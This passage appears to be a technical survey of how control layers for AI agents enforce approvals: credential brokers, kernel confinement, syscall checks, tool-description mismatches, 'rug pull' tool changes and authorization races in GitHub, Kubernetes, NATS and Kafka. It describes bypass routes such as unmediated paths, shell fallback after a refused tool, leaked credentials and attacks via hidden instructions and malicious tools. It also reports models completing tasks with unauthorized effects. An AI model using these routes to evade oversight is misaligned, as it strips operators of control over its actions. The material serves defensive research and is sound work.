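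A deployment can avoid relying on developers' memory by making unchecked actions impossible. One way is to give working credentials only to the control layer. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this to agents that manage cloud systems. The agent has no credentials for changing anything in production. A separate service certifies a proposed change, and the broker checks the certificate, creates a short-lived credential for that change, and records the result.

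The target systems must also refuse changes that don't come through the broker. On AWS, Amazon's cloud, an organization-wide rule denies high-risk changes unless the request comes from the broker or from a session that the broker created. The agent's account can submit proposals and read information. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, the agent's account has no permission to create, update or delete protected resources. A further check at the target rejects any change that lacks the identifiers of a valid certificate.

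These permissions are often coarser than the approved action. In He and Yu's example, an agent wants to open port 443 in a firewall to a range of internal addresses. AWS can limit a credential to adding inbound rules to one firewall group, but may not be able to limit it to one port. The request therefore goes through a proxy owned by the broker, which compares the port and addresses with the certificate. If neither the target nor the proxy can enforce some part of the approval, the broker refuses to create a credential.

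He and Yu give a proof sketch that an agent cannot change production without a valid, matching certificate. In their argument, an agent that tries to avoid the broker fails because it has no credentials and the target rejects other callers. Both of those conditions are assumptions of the theorem, so it doesn't apply if an old administrator key is still in a configuration file.

In their security tests, the broker or its proxy rejected all 1,000 cases in each of nine scenarios, including altered requests, reused certificates and outdated policies. Every request reached the broker or its proxy, so the results measure the broker's checks and again provide no evidence that the targets would have refused a direct call.

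The protection has other limits. AWS credentials last at least 15 minutes, so a leaked one stays valid after the change is done, although only for the operation and resource it names. The theorem does not cover emergency accounts for human operators and assumes that agents cannot obtain them. The broker controls changes but leaves the agent its own read access, so a company that wants to control who reads protected data would have to move those permissions behind the layer too. The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change, which matters little for work of this kind. An outage of the broker is a more serious problem because it blocks every change the agents try to make.

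The customer in He and Yu's paper can write the rules at the target because it controls its own cloud account. With another company's payment or messaging service, the customer may only be able to keep the one valid key in the control layer and cancel all the others. It then depends on the provider to reject the cancelled keys and on its own staff not to issue new ones.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) combines credential custody with network rules for agents that run on Kubernetes. The agent can connect only to the cluster's name service, the control layer and the model provider, so it has no route to the interface that controls the cluster. Tool servers behind the control layer hold the credentials and make the changes.

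His design also puts some rules at the target, where they apply even if an agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen credential. These rules forbid agents from deleting running services, reducing them to zero copies or changing the systems that control the cluster. The example rules identify an agent by the group its account belongs to, so they would not stop an agent using a credential from a different group. The connection to the model provider stays open, so data can still leave the cluster through it. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of the design but lists the tests it would still need.

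### Closing the network from the kernel

The kernel, the core of the operating system, can close routes that developers forget. Khan tried two ways to do this for network traffic. In one, he ran the agent and the gate in a network with no outside connections. In the other, he attached small programs to the kernel. These programs inspect each attempt to connect or send data and refuse every address except the gate's.

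In tests of all five Python frameworks inside the isolated network, SoundGate still corrected every failure it was meant to correct, and the kernel blocked a tool without a wrapper when it tried to connect to the outside. With this isolation, a forgotten wrapper causes a visible error the first time someone uses the tool, instead of letting the unchecked action succeed.

Khan's confined tests used scripted agents that needed no outside service, so they leave open how a confined tool would carry out an approved action on one. SoundGate grants permission, but the tool performs the action, and a tool that can reach only the gate cannot reach its target even after the gate approves the action. A live deployment would presumably need a proxy on the gate's side to carry the approved request, much as He and Yu's broker does.

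Closing the network also leaves local routes open. A process can write to a shared folder that another program acts on, pass messages to a program on the same machine, or share memory with it. Khan added a kernel filter that blocks these operations by default. A test tool succeeded through all three routes without the filter and through none with it. A finer control let the tool write only to its own working folder. These controls assume that the kernel has no flaw the tool can exploit, that nobody has tampered with the gate, and that the customer controls the machine. The last assumption fails if the provider hosts the agent.

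### Checking each system call

*AgentBouncer* judges individual system calls that use files, start programs, connect to a network or manage processes. Blocking whole categories of operation would stop software-writing agents from working, because they need a shell and many kinds of file access. Direct connections to the outside fail, so outbound traffic has to go through a proxy, which decrypts web requests to examine their address and content.

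Ordinary tasks required decisions on an average of 28,167 requests each. A list of standard permissions settled almost 97% of them, and stored decisions settled most of the rest. Only about eight per task went to a language model, which judged whether the operation was safe and whether the task needed it. This lengthened the average task from 60 seconds to 108.

The test set contained 340 attacks, which used hidden instructions, malicious tools, planted scripts and compromised code repositories. They succeeded in 99.41% of runs without a defence and in 10.59% with AgentBouncer. The agent completed about the same share of ordinary tasks with AgentBouncer (72.94%) as without it (71.47%).

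In another experiment, with the language model switched off and everything outside the standard list denied, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of ordinary tasks. This suggests that every attack passed through a point where AgentBouncer could have stopped it, and that the 36 earlier attacks succeeded because it wrongly allowed them, not because they bypassed it. Many of the 36 involved operations that did not look dangerous on their own, such as reading a configuration file.

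The comparison with other defences shows why the check has to come before the operation. A monitor called AgentSentinel watches events on the machine. If it classifies an event as harmful, it kills the responsible process. Attacks succeeded against it in 33.82% of runs. In 24 cases, it killed the process after the full damage was done.

AgentBouncer can monitor only what happens on the local machine during the run. It can examine a request to a remote tool, but not the system calls on that tool's server. It may also let the agent write a harmless-looking file that an automated job later executes outside its supervision.

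### Counting the paths

A claim of complete mediation is easier to assess if the paper lists the paths an action can take and says what happens on each. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) does this for Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Anima OS puts the check in the kernel, rather than in a library that the agent's own code could alter, and runs agents in a sandbox that cannot reach the kernel's memory.

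An earlier version of the paper reported 123 paths, all of them mediated. Son has withdrawn that claim. A rebuilt test counts 59 paths from agents to the system, of which 43 go through the gateway. The remaining 16 are not all gaps:

| Paths | Number | Does the gateway check them? |
|---|---|---|
| Functions, tools and system calls that Son classes as governed | 43 | Yes |
| Calls that only read descriptive information, such as the list of tools | 5 | No; Son says they need no decision |
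| Calls that touch no protected resource | 5 | No; Son says they need no decision |
| Calls that store or fetch data, or send or receive messages | 6 | No; Son plans to add checks |

If Son's classification is right, the gateway covers 43 of the 49 paths that need a decision, or about 88%. This is well short of complete mediation, because an agent can avoid the check through any of the other six. Son therefore claims complete mediation only for sandbox functions and MCP tools.

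The classification of operations also needs checking. Wang warns that calling an operation a read does not exempt it from mediation, since reading can disclose data or trigger hidden effects in a service. Listing the available tools is probably harmless, but someone other than the system's author should confirm that every other path marked as needing no decision is harmless too. Son's inventory covers only direct calls from the agent to the system, excludes kernel flaws, and assumes that the sandbox works correctly. An inventory can also go out of date when functions are added. Son added some after the first version, and the current version covers them.

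### Why a log cannot show prevention

Companies often introduce a control layer in a log-only mode, like that of AgentCore's gateway. Wang calls this shadow deployment and considers it useful for finding tools not connected to the layer and requests that the layer misinterprets. But it cannot show that the layer prevents anything, because the layer blocks nothing in this mode.

A log full of correct decisions is also weak evidence of what would happen under enforcement. The log covers only the actions that reached the layer, as Silverlock points out about activity logs in general. It also can't show what the agent does after a refusal, because the layer refuses nothing in log-only mode. The command-line agents described earlier could write a file through the shell after the file tool refused. In log-only mode, the file tool would have written the file, and the agent would have had no reason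 to try the shell.

Wang therefore recommends testing the deployment itself before relying on enforcement:

- Call the destination directly, with whatever credentials the agent really has, and confirm that it refuses.
- Stop the control layer and confirm that no other worker can carry out a protected action.
- List every path that can cause an effect, and compare the layer's records with those at the destination.
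- Leave any path that the layer only observes out of claims about what it enforces.

An emergency route may be legitimate, but Wang wants it to have its own authorization, a defined scope and a record of each use. A connector that silently proceeds when the control layer is unavailable would defeat the layer's purpose. He treats any unexplained bypass as a reason to halt the rollout, and adds that failing to find a bypass does not prove that none exists.

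Wang's own prototype does not yet meet this standard. The runner, the program that executes the agent's actions, holds a privileged token, and the destination service accepts a receipt from the runner without independently checking that the gate issued it. A malicious runner could therefore act without the gate's permission. Wang proposes either keeping the credentials where the runner cannot use them alone or having the destination verify each permission itself. The second remedy requires the destination's operator to cooperate.

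## When a tool cannot be held to what was approved

A deployment can pass every test that Wang recommends and still produce effects that nobody approved. The control layer approves a request, but the tool provider's software determines what the request does. The layer has to evaluate the request using the tool's name, description and schema, all of which the provider wrote. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the description is free text that the protocol doesn't validate. The schema can also contain free text in its notes on each field.

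### Descriptions that do not match the code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often these descriptions are wrong. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. Of these, 2,170 had no description at all, which left 17,030 to compare with their code. The comparison covers what a tool is for (Φ) and what it changes or discloses along the way (Ψ). A tool is inconsistent if

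Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual) or Ψ(actual) ⊄ Ψ(claimed)

The second condition applies when the code has an effect that the description leaves out. An effect that the description lists but the code never has does not count as an undeclared side effect.

A language model compared each description with the tool's code, following calls to helper functions up to three levels deep. It checked whether the two matched under one prompt, checked whether they conflicted under another, and settled disagreements under a third. The model flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those compared and 9.9% of the full collection. Flagged tools appeared on 775 servers, or 35%.

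The researchers checked 400 of the results by hand, half flagged and half cleared, and found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. If those error rates held across the collection, about 13% of the compared tools would be inconsistent. The miss rate affects this estimate more than the false alarm rate because the model cleared far more tools than it flagged.

Many of these faults harm only the user who wanted the job done. In the most common kind, at 35% of cases, the tool's description includes something the code doesn't do. About a quarter of the cases, or roughly 470 tools, mainly involve undeclared side effects. One tool was supposed to convert PDF files on the user's machine, but it uploaded them to an outside service. A control layer that classed it as a local tool could approve a call that sends a confidential file to that service.

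Another tool places orders on a cryptocurrency exchange. According to its description, the user must explicitly approve an order at a prompt before it goes ahead. The code contains no such prompt and submits the order immediately. If a company relied on that prompt as its approval step, orders would go through without approval.

Shi and colleagues attribute some mismatches to ordinary causes, such as code that changed while its description stayed the same. Their method needs the source code, so a customer can't use it on a remote service whose code is private.

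### Tools that change after approval

An accurate tool description can also become false. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, describes the "rug pull", in which a provider changes a tool after the user has approved it. In its example, the provider of a harmless tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0" later alters it to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload the matching files. The name and version stay the same, and MCP clients typically don't fetch and check the full definition again before each call, so the user sees no new approval prompt.

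A client can detect an edited definition by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and comparing it with a new hash later. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) recommends this for people who audit the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. Over 89 days, the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of server records and 3.3% of server descriptions had changed.

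The first rate counts changes to any part of a server's record, while the second counts only changes to the registry's own summary of the server, which is at most 100 characters. Neither covers the tool descriptions that a live server sends to an agent. A live server can also differ considerably from its record. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) notes that it may run a different version from the one listed or have settings that the listing doesn't show. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed as live, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

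A hash or signature of a tool's definition cannot reveal a change in the code behind the tool. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in *ProbeID* by repeatedly sending the same inputs to 59 tools from 16 published servers. Over eleven weeks, 7 of the tools began to give different responses although their version numbers were fixed. Three of those changed after the same version was reinstalled. The new responses weren't necessarily worse, but a customer who had approved one of those versions would no longer have been getting the behaviour that came with it.

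Chen and colleagues use this kind of testing as a defence in ProbeID. When a customer first accepts a tool, ProbeID sends it a bank of valid inputs and stores the responses, leaving out details such as timestamps that change every time. Before a later use, it sends a secret sample of the same inputs and compares the new responses with the stored ones. The number of probes needed in the worst case grows with 1/γ², where γ is the average difference between the old and new responses, so halving γ quadruples the number of probes.

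In a trial with an agent, ProbeID reduced the number of tasks that received corrupted data from 15 of 16 to 9. The agent succeeded at the same rate with and without it, so a company that monitored only task success would not have noticed the corruption. Two altered tools always passed because none of the stored inputs triggered the altered behaviour. A tool that gives the right answer while secretly copying the conversation elsewhere would pass too. Probing is also hard to use on the tools that matter most, since testing a payment tool would mean making payments unless the provider offers a test mode.

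### A merge with no fixed commit

A tool can match its description and never change, yet still do something the customer did not approve. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines this problem using GitHub, a code-hosting service. A GitHub pull request proposes a change to a shared body of code. While it is open, contributors can add more commits, which are saved versions of the code. Each commit has a unique identifier, called its SHA, and the latest commit is called the head.

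Suppose an application reviews pull request 42 when its head is commit *h*₁ and approves the merge. The agent works through GitHub's official MCP server. In the version that Santos-Grueiro tested, the server's merge tool has no way to specify a commit, so it merges whatever the head is when GitHub carries out the request. If someone adds commit *h*₂ between the review and the merge, GitHub merges code that nobody has approved.

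The control layer has three possible actions, and none of them solves the problem:

- It can merge, but the head may have moved to *h*₂.
- It can read the head again, but the head may move after that reading, however many times the layer repeats it.
- It can abort, but if the head hasn't moved, this blocks a merge that the company approved and needs.

Majid's contract would not help either. It requires the control layer to fix the exact content of a request and check the approval again immediately before sending it. Here the content is "merge pull request 42", which stays the same when the pull request's head commit changes.

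GitHub's REST API has a safeguard that the tool omits. A caller can include the SHA of the reviewed commit when requesting a merge, and GitHub rejects the merge if the head no longer matches. GitHub checks this as part of the merge, so no commit can be added between the check and the merge.

Developers can miss the option even when it is available. Bazel's *bcr-pr-reviewer*, a bot that reviews pull requests for a software build tool, calls the REST API directly. It used to read the head a second time, stop if the head had changed, and otherwise merge without specifying a commit. This left a gap between the check and the merge, which a developer closed by passing the SHA of the commit the bot had analysed. The developer described the fix as a precaution and reported no case of the bot merging the wrong code.

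Santos-Grueiro also checked how often agent tools lose controls of this kind. For each of 20 operations, he followed one relevant control from the provider's native interface, through its software development kit, to the tool that an agent would call. The development kits kept the control in all 20 cases. The tools kept it in 11, omitted it in 2, weakened it in 2, and moved it to a different decision point in 5. All nine changes occurred in the last step, where someone wrapped a working interface for use by an agent. He doesn't offer these counts as an estimate for tools in general.

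### From the grant to the effect

To say exactly what goes wrong, Santos-Grueiro follows a permission through five stages:

*g* → *a* → *c* → *F* → *e*

In the merge example, they are:

- *g*, the grant: the application's decision to accept the reviewed commit *h*₁.
- *a*, the authorization issued under that grant: permission to merge pull request 42 at *h*₁.
- *c*, the carrier: the request on its way through GitHub's systems. In other cases the carrier is a queued job, a retry or a program that is already running.
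- *F*, the effect frontier: the last point at which anyone can still prevent the effect. Here it is the moment when GitHub performs the merge.
- *e*, the effect: the merge of a particular commit.

The frontier is a point in the provider's process, and it may not coincide with the provider's reply. A provider may report success before the effect happens, or long after the last moment anyone could have stopped it. Undoing the effect later doesn't count as preventing it, because the violation has already occurred.

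An effect *e* is acceptable after a history of earlier effects *H* if

Permitted(*a*, *e*) ∧ φ(*H* · *e*) = 1

The first part requires the authorization to cover this effect. The second requires the application's policy, φ, to accept the whole history with *e* added. The history matters because an effect such as a payment can be acceptable the first time but not the second.

A carrier is open if it can still reach an unacceptable effect before the control layer has another chance to intervene. An authorization is effect-closed when it has no open carriers left. A grant is fully closed when nobody can obtain a new authorization under it and every authorization already issued is effect-closed. Many revocation procedures check only the first condition. A company might withdraw an agent's permission to place orders and confirm that the supplier refuses new ones, while an order the supplier accepted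 a second earlier is still in its queue.

Effect closure doesn't require all work to stop. If a merge request includes the SHA of *h*₁, it can continue after the control layer has moved on, because the only possible effects are the approved merge and no merge.

### Why a cleverer control layer does not help

Santos-Grueiro then asks whether any control layer could do better with the same tool. He calls an interface realizable if some strategy, using only the information and actions that the interface provides, meets all of these conditions:

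- No unacceptable effect ever happens.
- Whenever the layer reports that something is closed, the report is true.
- Every request gets a response within a set limit.
- The work that the company requires gets done.

Without the last condition, a layer could satisfy the others by refusing everything.

The GitHub tool fails because two situations look identical to the control layer but require different decisions. He calls such a pair an authorization twin. In both situations, the last reading of the head returns *h*₁.

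| Action after the last reading | Head stays at *h*₁ | Head moves to *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Completes the required merge | Merges unreviewed code |
| Read again | Makes no progress | Makes no progress, and the head may move after the new reading |
| Abort | Blocks the required merge | Prevents the bad merge |

A strategy chooses its action from what the layer has observed. The observations are the same in both situations, so the strategy must make the same choice in both, and every choice is wrong in one of them. More computing power, a longer memory or a better model would not change this, because the missing fact is whether the head will move. Choosing at random doesn't guarantee success either, since every action the layer might pick can fail.

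The general result covers cases with more than two situations. Let *q* be the layer's state of information, meaning every history consistent with what it has observed so far, and let *q*₀ be the state at the start. Let *G* be the set of states in which the required work is complete, the layer has responded truthfully, and nothing unacceptable has happened or can follow. Working backwards from *G*,

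Win₀ = *G*

Winₙ₊₁ = *G* ∪ Pre(Winₙ)

Pre(*X*) contains each safe state from which the layer has at least one action that leads into *X* whatever the provider does. The first step therefore adds the states that are one guaranteed move from success, the second adds those that are two moves away, and so on. If 𝒲 is the set of all states added in this way, the theorem is

the interface is realizable ⇔ *q*₀ ∈ 𝒲

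In the GitHub case, *q*₀ is the state after the layer has read *h*₁. Merging doesn't guarantee an outcome in *G*, because GitHub may merge *h*₂. Reading again leaves the layer in the same position, and aborting leaves the required merge undone. No action is certain to reach *G*, so *q*₀ is never added to 𝒲.

Santos-Grueiro's software, EffectBound, records this reasoning as a losing certificate. For each action available in each safe state, the certificate lists a possible outcome from which the layer still can't guarantee success. A separate program can check the certificate without relying on EffectBound.

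The theorem is about guarantees, and Santos-Grueiro makes no claim about probabilities. A control layer that reads the head just before merging leaves less time for a new commit to arrive, so accidental bad merges should become rarer. An attacker who can add commits could still try to add one in that time.

The argument also applies only to a control layer confined to the MCP tool. Changing what the layer can observe or do, or how the provider behaves, may solve the problem. For example, a company could have its control layer call GitHub's REST API directly and include the SHA, or add the missing option to its own copy of the tool.

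### Six paths in four systems

Santos-Grueiro tested the idea on six paths in GitHub and three widely used infrastructure systems: Kubernetes; NATS, which passes messages between programs; and Kafka, which stores streams of records on servers called brokers. In each trial, he generally authorized some work, stalled it, changed the permission or the circumstances, waited for the system's usual sign of success, and then released the work. He repeated the trials with a repair in place.

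| Path | What goes wrong | Forbidden effects without repair | Repair | Forbidden effects with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub merge | The head moves after the review | 25 of 25 | Bind | 0 of 25 |
| NATS redelivery | NATS delivers one authorized request twice | 10 of 10 | Bind | 0 of 10 |
| Kubernetes object | A later step alters an object after its check | 25 of 25 | Re-enter | 0 of 25 |
| Kubernetes permission | A request continues after someone deletes the permission behind it | 30 of 30 | Re-enter | 0 of 30 |
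| NATS purge | A program still holds a message after NATS has cleared it | 30 of 30 | Fence | 0 of 30 |
| Kafka write | An old write request outlasts the permission behind it | 10 of 10 | Fence | 0 of 10 |

With the repairs, all the authorized work he tested also finished. The rates without repairs are so high because he arranged the timing to cause the failure, so they show that the failures can happen but not how often they would in normal use. The GitHub figures come from pairs of direct calls to the REST API, one with the SHA and one without. One more run, through the official MCP server, confirmed that the server merges the new commit.

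**Bind** ties the effect to the identity that the application approved. This is the commit for GitHub and, for NATS, an identifier computed from the authorization and the content of the request, so that a second delivery of the same request has no further effect. NATS keeps these identifiers only for a set period. When Santos-Grueiro set the period to half a second and repeated a request after 0.8 seconds, NATS recorded the effect twice.

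**Re-enter** repeats the check after the last change that could matter. Kubernetes passes a new object through a series of steps, some of which may alter it. In one test, an object passed an early check, and a later step then gave it extra privileges. Checking the final version rejected all 25 altered objects and accepted all 25 that the test required it to accept. In the other Kubernetes test, Santos-Grueiro paused a request after it passed its permission check, then deleted the permission. Kubernetes refused new requests but still completed the paused one in all 30 trials. Adding a second check prevented this.

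**Fence** delays reporting that a permission has ended until work already past the check can no longer cause a forbidden effect. In the NATS purge test, NATS reported after the purge that it had no stored messages and none awaiting acknowledgement. Those counts were correct but misleading, because they covered only what NATS itself held. A program had already received one of the messages and went on to publish the result. The repair waits for the program to finish before reporting that the authorization is closed.

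### The Kafka write that outlived its permission

Kafka received the most detailed study, partly because Santos-Grueiro's first analysis of it stopped too early. The aim was to withdraw a program's permission to write and be certain that no write under that permission would follow.

After Kafka reports that it has deleted the permission, a broker that hasn't yet applied the deletion can still accept a write. Santos-Grueiro therefore waited until every broker had applied it. His model treated revocation as complete at that point, and it was right that no broker would authorize a new write. But when he paused a write that a broker had already authorized, waited for all the brokers to apply the deletion, and then released the write, Kafka still added the record to its log. The model had ended at the permission check, but the effect frontier came later, when the broker added the record.

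His fix, Effect Fence, gives each request a lease when it passes the permission check. The request holds the lease until its record is in the log. The lease records which version of the permissions the broker applied. When a permission is withdrawn, Effect Fence closes that version, prevents new leases under it, and waits for the existing ones to end. It reports success only when every broker has applied the withdrawal and no old lease remains.

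Effect Fence has to both block new requests and wait for old ones. Santos-Grueiro tested two versions that only blocked new requests and one that only waited for old ones, and the old write remained possible in all eight runs of each. He also built a version that held up every request on the broker. It was safe, but it delayed unrelated work that Effect Fence let continue.

The protection noticeably slows processing. With 32 programs writing at once, the full version reduced the number of records processed per second by a median of 18.9%. It also added 89 milliseconds to the 99th-percentile delay, the time within which 99% of requests finish. With 128 programs, the figures were 15.0% and 2.3 milliseconds. These figures are a rough guide because the test system was small and results varied widely between runs.

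### Which repairs need the provider

A control layer can select one of these repairs, but it can't always install it. Its options depend on who controls the software at the effect frontier.

Bind requires the provider to compare the approved identity with the real one at the moment the action takes effect. GitHub and NATS already do this, so their customers need only a tool that passes the approved identity along. If a service does not offer this check, customers cannot add it from outside, because the real identity could change between a separate check and the action.

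Re-enter requires a way to run a check late in the provider's process. Kubernetes lets cluster operators add checks, so a company that runs its own cluster can make the repair itself. If another company runs the service, normally only that company can make the repair. The Kubernetes repair still leaves a small gap because the second permission check and the storage of the object are separate steps.

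With Fence, someone has to track unfinished work. In the NATS purge test, that work was in the application's own code, where the customer could track it. The Kafka repair needed 644 lines of code running inside the brokers, at the point where they write to the log. A company that rents Kafka from a provider usually couldn't install that code.

An earlier paper, Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), develops a form of Re-enter in which the receiving service takes part. When the service is about to make a change, it must have a complete and current justification for that exact effect. It can validate the justification itself or use up a single-use permission in the same indivisible step as the change. The service therefore won't make the change if the permission has been withdrawn, even a moment earlier.

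The same paper identifies 17 security advisories, all since fixed, in three deployed agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover the effect that followed, even though nothing had changed in between. In the other 5, the facts behind the approval changed, but the approval remained in force.

Asking the model to check for itself was not a reliable substitute. Santos-Grueiro gave five models the authorization rule in their instructions. When they received timely notice that an approval had changed, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized effects, and the other two avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five usually completed the task with an unauthorized effect, even when they could have found the change by reading the current state.

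### What the machine-checked proofs leave open

EffectBound works from what Santos-Grueiro calls a contract, a finite description of the provider's behaviour, the interface, the application's policy and the required work. He used Lean to prove the realizability theorem for such contracts. He also used it to check 17 certificates, of which 2 identify a winning strategy and 15 rule one out, and to determine whether the authorization was closed in four versions of the NATS purge contract.

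All of these results take the contract as given. They don't establish that it includes every path through the provider's systems or that the provider always behaves as described. For example, a Lean proof would not reveal a queue inside GitHub that the analyst didn't know about. The first Kafka analysis reached a wrong result because it left out a path from the permission checks to the log, even though its reasoning about the checks themselves was sound. The results also assume that every relevant call passes through the control layer and that the agent has no other credentials.

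With a black box, it is easier to be confident that a tool cannot give a guarantee than that it can. A contract may wrongly seem safe if the analyst overlooks a path through the provider, and a customer can't list the hidden paths. The analyst may also wrongly conclude that safety is impossible after overlooking an action that the interface offers, but a customer can usually list those actions because the interface has to publish them.

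EffectBound requires at least two kinds of evidence for each claim about a provider, drawn from documentation, source code or schemas, and controlled experiments. If the evidence for part of a contract is missing, it returns "unsupported" instead of a verdict. But it can't flag a path that appears in neither the evidence nor the contract. Santos-Grueiro wrote both the contracts and the tests, so a second analyst might find paths that he missed. The source code for Kubernetes, NATS, Kafka and GitHub's MCP server is public, so he had far more evidence than a customer of a closed service would have.

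The providers may have done nothing wrong. Santos-Grueiro reported the GitHub, NATS and Kafka findings privately to the maintainers without alleging that any system had broken its own rules. The NATS maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, and the other two discussions were still open when he submitted the paper.

In a separate check of how EffectBound handles missing evidence, Santos-Grueiro selected eight operations from a list of 16. EffectBound classified seven as unsupported because the evidence did not establish the path to the effect, the link between the work and its authorization, or the meaning of the provider's reply. The verdict for the eighth, the NATS purge, was that no control layer could guarantee closure without a repair.

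## When the provider's reply is missing, ambiguous or false

After a control layer sends a purchase order, it usually gets the outcome from the supplier's reply. If the request times out, the control layer gets the same result whether the supplier never received the order, the supplier accepted it but the network lost the confirmation, or the order is still waiting in a queue.

*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) explains why the layer then has to choose between safety and availability. If it places the order with a second supplier, the company may receive two deliveries, but if it stops, the company may receive none, even though a second order would have been harmless. The layer can't always choose correctly because it has to respond the same way to identical timeouts. Only more information or help from the supplier can remove the dilemma.

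Majid's contract, which counts a timeout as unknown, distinguishes four states in all:

- **Not sent:** the host still holds its unused right to send the request.
- **Succeeded:** evidence establishes that the required effect took place.
- **Failed:** evidence establishes that the request did not complete, and the record includes any partial effects.
- **Unknown:** the request may have gone out, and the host cannot determine whether it took effect.

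An error message alone doesn't show that an action failed, since a service can make a change and then hit an error while preparing its reply. Similarly, when an operator sends an agent an instruction such as "stop" or "revoke", a missing acknowledgement doesn't show that the instruction never arrived (Abak, 2026). Abak's paper, *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. It requires systems that report what happened to such an instruction to be able to report "unknown".

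### Retrying with another supplier

Waghmare and Sufi measured the drawbacks of each choice with the Open Process Control Plane (OPCP), a control layer that can send a request to any of several suppliers. After a definite failure, meaning the supplier did not carry out the requested action, OPCP tries another supplier. After an unknown outcome, it stops and records which supplier to ask. If the caller retries with the same key, OPCP goes back to that supplier.

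The experiment covered 12 scenarios, each with 50 variants of the request, under four policies, for a total of 2,400 episodes. Waghmare and Sufi compared OPCP with a similarly cautious policy they assembled from standard parts, one that tried the next supplier after every error, and one that stopped after every error. The requests came from a script and the suppliers were simulated. The experiment included no language model, so its results don't show how an agent would react to an unknown outcome.

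In three scenarios, the supplier had performed the effect but OPCP received no valid reply, because the call timed out, the reply was malformed, or the reply lacked the required evidence. Retrying with another supplier duplicated the effect in all 50 variants of each scenario. OPCP caused no duplicates but left the caller not knowing the outcome. In another scenario, the call timed out before the supplier had done anything. Retrying with another supplier then completed all 50 requests without a duplicate, while OPCP completed none.

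When a supplier definitely refused a request, OPCP completed all 50 requests through another supplier, while the policy that stopped after every error completed none. The policy built from standard parts matched OPCP on every fault, so a company could get the same protection without adopting OPCP. The results are all or nothing because the 50 variants repeat the same fault with different contents, and the results don't measure how often such faults occur.

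### What survives a restart

A control layer can also lose track of an outcome by crashing. In another 60 episodes, Waghmare and Sufi killed OPCP at one of three points and restarted it with the order of preferred suppliers reversed. They varied whether OPCP kept its records in memory or on disk, and whether each supplier recognized repeated requests (deduplication). There were five runs of each combination, and 25 of the 60 runs produced a duplicate:

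| When OPCP crashed | Memory, suppliers deduplicate | Memory, no deduplication | Disk, suppliers deduplicate | Disk, no deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the effect | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| After the effect, before the supplier's reply | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| After OPCP had a result, before the caller received it | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

When OPCP kept its records in memory, it lost its record of the first request and sent the request again, this time to the other supplier. Deduplication didn't help because that supplier had not received the first one. When OPCP kept its records on disk, it returned to the original supplier, which repeated the effect unless it detected the duplicate. If the result was already on disk, OPCP could return it without contacting either supplier.

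All 60 runs eventually reported success to the caller, so a company that counted successful replies would have missed every duplicate. OPCP keeps its records in memory by default. Saving them securely to disk raised the median time for a small transaction from 0.20 to 0.42 milliseconds, which seems a small delay to accept for protection against a second purchase.

### Why looking first can fail

Before retrying, the control layer could ask the provider whether the effect exists. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested software that does this and found significantly fewer duplicates in every setting. But the check can only find an effect that has already happened.

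Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking can guarantee exactly one effect if the original request may still be on its way. Suppose a request without protection against repeats times out at time *t*₀, and the provider's records show each effect after a lag of λ. In one case, the request never takes effect. In the other, it takes effect at *t*₀ + δ. Consider any rule that relies only on what the layer observes and always completes the task within time *T* in the first case. The rule must resend the request by *t*₀ + *T*, because the task cannot be completed otherwise. If δ > *T* + λ, the layer's observations up to that point are the same in both cases, so it also resends the request in the second case, and the original later takes effect as well.

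Li also measured the problem in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services, using nine recent models in 25,930 episodes. The agents had instructions to perform every action exactly once. When the service had acted and only its acknowledgement was missing, the six strongest models caused duplicates in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the request was still in flight and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of episodes; GPT-6 Astra did best, at 25%.

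Waiting before the check solves the problem if the provider guarantees a maximum delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a control layer that waited two minutes produced exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. Li then let the delay vary between 40 seconds and two hours. Waiting five minutes succeeded in 67% of those episodes, and waiting an hour in 84%. Few providers publish a maximum, according to Li, so a customer usually can't know how long to wait.

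Being able to check whether a write had happened could make duplicates more likely. In faults where the service did perform the write, at once or later, the strongest models duplicated 28% of the writes they could check in an up-to-date record and 13% of those they had no way to check. Without a record, the agents usually asked a human operator, who in the simulation could see what had happened. A real operator might have only the same incomplete records as the agent.

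### Using idempotency keys

An idempotency key lets the layer retry a request without knowing whether the first attempt took effect. In LIMBO's billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, repeating a key with the same details returns the original charge, and repeating it with different details produces an error. If a service acts on each key at most once, the layer can resend the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. Li proves that this produces exactly one effect, even if the original request arrives late.

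Most of the writes in LIMBO did not originally accept keys. When Li added keys to all of them, duplicates from late requests fell from 61% of episodes to 9%, across four models. Duplicates from redelivery, where the network delivers one request twice, fell from 74% to 7%. In a redelivery, the agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check for a duplicate, and only a key that it sent in advance can prevent one. For writes without keys, a customer's own software can't guarantee exactly one effect. In Li's tests, even an idealized control layer that could see requests still in flight achieved this in only 87% of episodes.

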